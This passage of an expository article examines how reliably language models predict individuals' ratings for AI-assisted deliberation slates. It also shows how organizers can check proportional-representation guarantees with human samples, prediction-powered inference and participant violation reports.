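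These results seem to contradict some well-known successes, but an accuracy figure means little without a baseline. In a study that Ahn and colleagues cite, agents built from two-hour interviews reproduced people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that agents with only demographic information achieved about 70 percent. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an accuracy of 74.8 percent for models with detailed personal records, 74.6 percent with demographics alone and 62.9 percent for random answers.

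GPT-4o's result in the abortion pilot holds up better, because a method that predicts the same rating for everybody would order only 50 percent of the pairs about a single statement correctly, compared with GPT-4o's 83.3 percent. GPT-4o probably did better because it was given what each participant wrote about abortion and their ratings of four similar statements, whereas the descriptions in Ahn and colleagues' datasets were mostly about other things. Their results also varied by subject. The model captured about a quarter of people's stable, question-specific differences on questions about support for policies, and almost none on most other questions. An organizer should therefore ask participants to write about the topic itself rather than rely on a general profile.

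The newest models have done well at a different task, predicting what share of a population will choose each answer. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) expresses a model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be equally accurate on average. The best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5.2, matched a sample of 23 people on older survey questions and 49 on polls conducted after its training. If a question splits the population 60 to 40, a sample of 49 typically misses by about seven percentage points. The worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error.

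### Why a test can't establish β

The average error of 0.93 points doesn't establish β, which is the largest error in any prediction. Up to 31 percent of the predictions could be off by three points with the others exactly right, since 0.31 × 3 = 0.93.

Checking the largest error instead of the average helps only a little. Suppose an organizer checks 500 randomly chosen predictions and none is off by more than two points. If 0.6 percent of all predictions had larger errors, the chance that the sample included none of them would be 0.994^500, or about 5 percent. The organizer can therefore be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.6 percent of predictions have larger errors. But in a run with 100,000 predictions, that could still be almost 600, and a single one is enough to make β larger than two. To be certain, the organizer would have to ask everybody about every candidate statement, which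 would make the predictions unnecessary.

The checked predictions must also resemble the ones the procedure will use. The pilot tested predictions about five statements written in advance, but the procedure selects statements for their high predicted ratings, which are more likely to be overestimates.

### Why nobody can measure γ

The parameter γ compares the number of people who support the model's statement with the number who would support the best possible one. The first number is easy to find by asking people, but the second is unknown.

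Suppose a generative query covers 80 people, and 24 of them support the statement that the model returns. If a participant then writes a statement of the same length that 32 people support, γ is at most 24/32 = 0.75. If someone finds one with 40 supporters, γ is at most 0.6. Further searching can lower this limit but not raise it, and failing to find a better statement doesn't show that none exists. The only certain lower limit is 24/80 = 0.3, because no statement can have more than 80 supporters. The slate theorem protects groups of about 1.7 times the usual size when γ is 0.6, but only groups of about 3.3 times the usual size when γ is 0.3. The theorem uses the lowest γ of any query, so a good result on one query isn't enough.

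Fish and colleagues instead compared GPT-4o's statements with those written by participants. They took random groups of four people and scored each statement by the lowest rating anyone in the group would give it. GPT-4o's statement beat all four of the group's own statements 61 percent of the time, compared with an expected 20 percent if it were only as good as theirs. This shows that GPT-4o wrote better compromises than the participants, but not how close its compromises came to the best possible ones. GPT-4o also predicted the ratings for this test, so errors in its predictions could have affected the result.

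### A checking procedure

An organizer who can't verify the theorem's conditions can still look for signs that they fail, and can check the final slate directly.

1. **Hold out real ratings.** Ask participants to rate several statements, including some that the procedure wrote in a trial run. Have the model predict each rating without seeing it. Compare its errors with those from predicting the average, and count the large errors separately.
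2. **Test by subgroup.** For each group, calculate the average of the predicted rating minus the real one. If the result is clearly negative for a statement that the group likes, the model underrates that statement for the group as a whole. The groups should include people who wrote very little.
3. **Have a fresh sample rate the slate.** These people should come from the same population but not have contributed any of the text. If the slate only has to represent the participants, as in a citizens' assembly, the participants should rate it themselves.
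4. **Search for violations.** Ask the same people to rate other statements too. For each of these statements and each rating level, count the people who rate it at that level or higher and their assigned statement lower. If they make up at least 1/*k* of the sample, the slate violates balanced justified representation in the sample under that assignment.

With 100 people, 1,000 statements and six rating levels, the counting in step 4 takes 600,000 comparisons, which is trivial for a computer. Getting the ratings is the hard part, and simulated people are a poor source of them. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built agents from the records of real survey respondents and compared them with the panel of a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how those opinions changed.

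### How many people a check needs

If *n* randomly chosen people say whether they support a statement, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured share differs from the true one by more than ε to

2·exp(−2*n*ε²).

For a margin of five percentage points (ε = 0.05) and 95 percent confidence, *n* must be at least ln(40)/0.005, or about 740. To be confident about *M* statements at once, the organizer can add up their chances of error, which replaces ln(40) with ln(40*M*).

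| Shares to estimate within 5 points | People who must rate each statement |
|---|---|
| 1 statement | 740 |
| 100 statements | 1,660 |
| 100 statements at six rating levels each | 2,020 |
| 10,000 statements | 2,580 |

As statements are added, the number of people needed per statement grows slowly, but the total number of ratings grows much faster. With 1,660 people for each of 100 statements, the check needs 166,000 ratings. If each person rates ten statements, that takes 16,600 people. The formula also applies separately to each subgroup, so estimating support among people under 30 to within five points takes 740 people under 30. With 100 people, as in the pilot, the margin is 14 points.

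The organizer can apply this to the search for violations by comparing each tested statement with each person's favorite on the slate. Suppose the slate has five places, so a group needs 20 percent of the population to deserve a statement. If more than 25 percent of the sample rate a tested statement at 5 or higher and everything on the slate below 5, the organizer can be 95 percent confident that the slate violates balanced justified representation. Assigning people to different statements on the slate could not fix this, because nobody can get one they like better than their favorite.

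A share below 15 percent is less conclusive. It rules out this kind of complaint about the tested statement, but some people don't get their favorite in a balanced assignment. Comparing with favorites amounts to testing plain justified representation, which Hafid and colleagues consider too weak for selecting opinions. On a slate of seven, two very popular opinions can be enough to satisfy it, whatever the other five are. The organizer should also run the count in step 4 with the actual assignment.

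The organizer has to choose the tested statements before seeing the ratings. Anyone who writes new statements after studying the results needs a new sample to test them.

Even a very large sample can't show that a slate has no violations, because balanced justified representation applies to every possible statement and the check covers only those that somebody included. The pilot's search used five statements, all written by GPT-4o, so it could not have found a violation based on a position that GPT-4o never wrote down.

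### Asking one model to grade another

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers often grade with a second model, or with a second prompt for the same model. Boehmer and colleagues graded PROSE's slates with a second GPT-4o prompt, because PROSE selects statements that score well on its own predictions.

They tested both prompts on real votes from the Polis consultation in Bowling Green. For each of 51 users, they took five comments the user had voted for and five the user had voted against. Both prompts rated the first five higher on average for 84 percent of users. The predictions therefore usually identify which group of comments a user prefers, but this is an easy test because averaging over five comments hides many individual mistakes.

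The two prompts also disagreed about how large the gap between the two sets of comments was for each user, with a correlation of only 0.13. Boehmer and colleagues take this as evidence that the prompts are fairly independent, which makes it less likely that PROSE did well only because its errors matched the grader's. But the low correlation also means that at least one prompt is a poor measure of how strongly people feel.

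*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports a larger test that compared model graders with people directly. In it, 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on a public issue and rated a summary of other people's opinions. Models from 2025 then read the same material and predicted the ratings. The correlation between predicted and human ratings did not exceed 0.4 on any of the four qualities tested, including how well the summary represented the person's opinion.

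A small model trained on 3,600 of the human judgments did better, with an average correlation of about 0.48. No grader could have reached 1, because people with similar opinions don't always give the same rating. The trained model also ranked five summary-writing models by how well they represented people, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.6 with the human ranking. With only five models, a random ranking would match the human ranking at least that well about one time in six.

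Agreement between graders is also weak evidence that they are right, because models share many of their errors. In Bang and colleagues' study, the two best models' answers were almost three times closer to each other than to the true answers. When the best model missed by more than five percentage points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93 percent of the time.

### Correcting predictions with a few human answers

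Human answers can also correct a model's predictions. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, test a method called prediction-powered inference. The model predicts an answer for everybody, and a random sample of people give their real answers. The estimate is then

average prediction for everybody + average of (real answer − prediction) in the sample.

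Suppose a model predicts that 46 percent of a city's residents support a statement. The organizer asks 400 residents. The model predicted 45 percent support among these 400, but 52 percent of them support the statement. The predictions were seven points too low in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 46 + 7 = 53 percent.

The correction works even if the model is biased, because the same bias affects both averages and cancels out. A bad model makes the estimate less precise but not systematically wrong. If suitably scaled predictions explain a share *R*² of the variance in people's answers, *n* real answers combined with the predictions give as precise an estimate as *n*/(1 − *R*²) real answers without a model. An *R*² of 0.1 is therefore equivalent to having about 11 percent more real answers.

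The benefits so far are modest. Wei and Zhu applied the method to 83 questions from two large US surveys, using only information such as age, education and income. Statistical models trained on survey data increased the effective sample size by 7 to 12 percent, and language models increased it by less. An organizer with 740 real answers would get the precision of 790 to 830 answers. The gain could be larger in a deliberation if the model can read what people wrote about the topic.

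Bang and colleagues combine the two sources more simply, by treating the model's prediction as extra respondents. If the model is worth 23 people, 100 real answers plus the prediction are worth 123 answers. This average can't support a 95 percent guarantee about a particular statement, because on a question where the model is badly wrong, the extra respondents pull the estimate away from the truth. Wei and Zhu's method corrects for this bias.

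Including real answers in the prompt also improves a model's estimates. On recent US polls, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 people on its own. Combining it with 12 other models added only 1.5 people, but showing it the real results of three other questions from the same survey added 7. Real results helped most with estimates for subgroups. For a group such as one party's voters, the model alone was worth 27 members of the group, but 163 when it saw how the whole population had answered the question. An organizer who has measured a statement's overall support can therefore use a model to make a first estimate of which groups have unusually low support, and then interview people from those groups.

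*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of interviews among several questions before collecting any answers. In Wei and Zhu's formula, the uncertainty comes mostly from how much the model's errors vary from person to person, so questions with more variable errors need more interviews.

All these methods estimate totals, so a slate procedure still has to rely on individual predictions when it assigns people to statements.

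### Letting participants look for violations

People who feel unrepresented are well placed to find the missing statement. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues propose to "trust, but verify". After the procedure produces a slate, participants vote on the slate and on one another's statements. The organizer adopts the slate only if no participant's statement reveals a violation of balanced justified representation. Otherwise the organizer repeats the process, or uses the votes to choose a slate that satisfies the axiom for the statements people voted on.

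With this safeguard, the result is as representative as an ordinary vote on participants' statements could guarantee, however wrong the model was. Unlike reserving places for human statements, it lets the model write the whole slate when the model does well. But it requires many more votes, because participants have to rate one another's statements every time. It also requires them to vote honestly.

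In *Learning Proportional Committees from Violation Feedback*, Connor (2026) asks how often an organizer would have to revise a slate if people reported violations instead of filling in complete ballots. In this model, each person either approves of a statement or doesn't. The organizer proposes a slate of *k* statements from a fixed list. If the slate is unrepresentative, someone reports a statement that is missing from it, and the organizer proposes a new slate.

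One of Connor's two axioms, PJR+, applies to any group that is large enough to deserve ℓ places on the slate and whose members all approve of the same missing statement. The slate must contain at least ℓ statements that each have the approval of at least one member of the group. The organizer can satisfy this by keeping every reported statement on all later slates. Connor proves that at most *k* slates then fail, regardless of population size.

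The proof counts the groups behind the reports. When a group that deserves ℓ places has a valid complaint, its members approve of fewer than ℓ statements on the slate. If the group shares a member with an earlier group, that member approves of the earlier group's statement, which is still on the slate, so the group overlaps with at most ℓ − 1 earlier groups. The proof then sets aside the latest group and the earlier groups it overlaps with, and repeats this with the remaining groups. Each step sets aside at most ℓ reports and uses up at least ℓ*n*/*k* people, and no person is used twice. Since there are only *n* people, there can be at most *k* reports.

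A stricter axiom, EJR+, requires at least one member of the group to approve of ℓ statements on the slate. Under this axiom, keeping every reported statement no longer works. Suppose two people share a slate of two. Each has a favorite that only they approve of, and both approve of a third statement. If the slate holds both favorites, the pair can still complain, because together they deserve two places but each approves of only one statement on it. Adding the third statement would mean removing a favorite.

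Connor's method for EJR+ instead swaps statements according to a score that gives more weight to people with little representation. It needs at most *k*²(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*) rejected slates, which is 57 for five places and 292 for ten. Each report must also identify the group. If reports include only the missing statement, the organizer can replace a randomly chosen statement in the slate with it, and the same limits apply to the average number of rejections.

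These results don't directly cover balanced justified representation or graded ratings. They also assume that every report is true and that someone reports a violation whenever one exists. The organizer can test a report by polling about 740 people on the missing statement and the current slate. With ten places, though, a group needs only 10 percent, so the poll's five-point margin is wide. The assumption that someone will report every violation is harder to satisfy when the options are free text. The limit of *k* rejections doesn't depend on how many statements are on the list, but somebody still has to think of the missing statement and find out that enough others agree with it. If the reports stop, the slate may be representative, or the people it leaves out may not have found one another.
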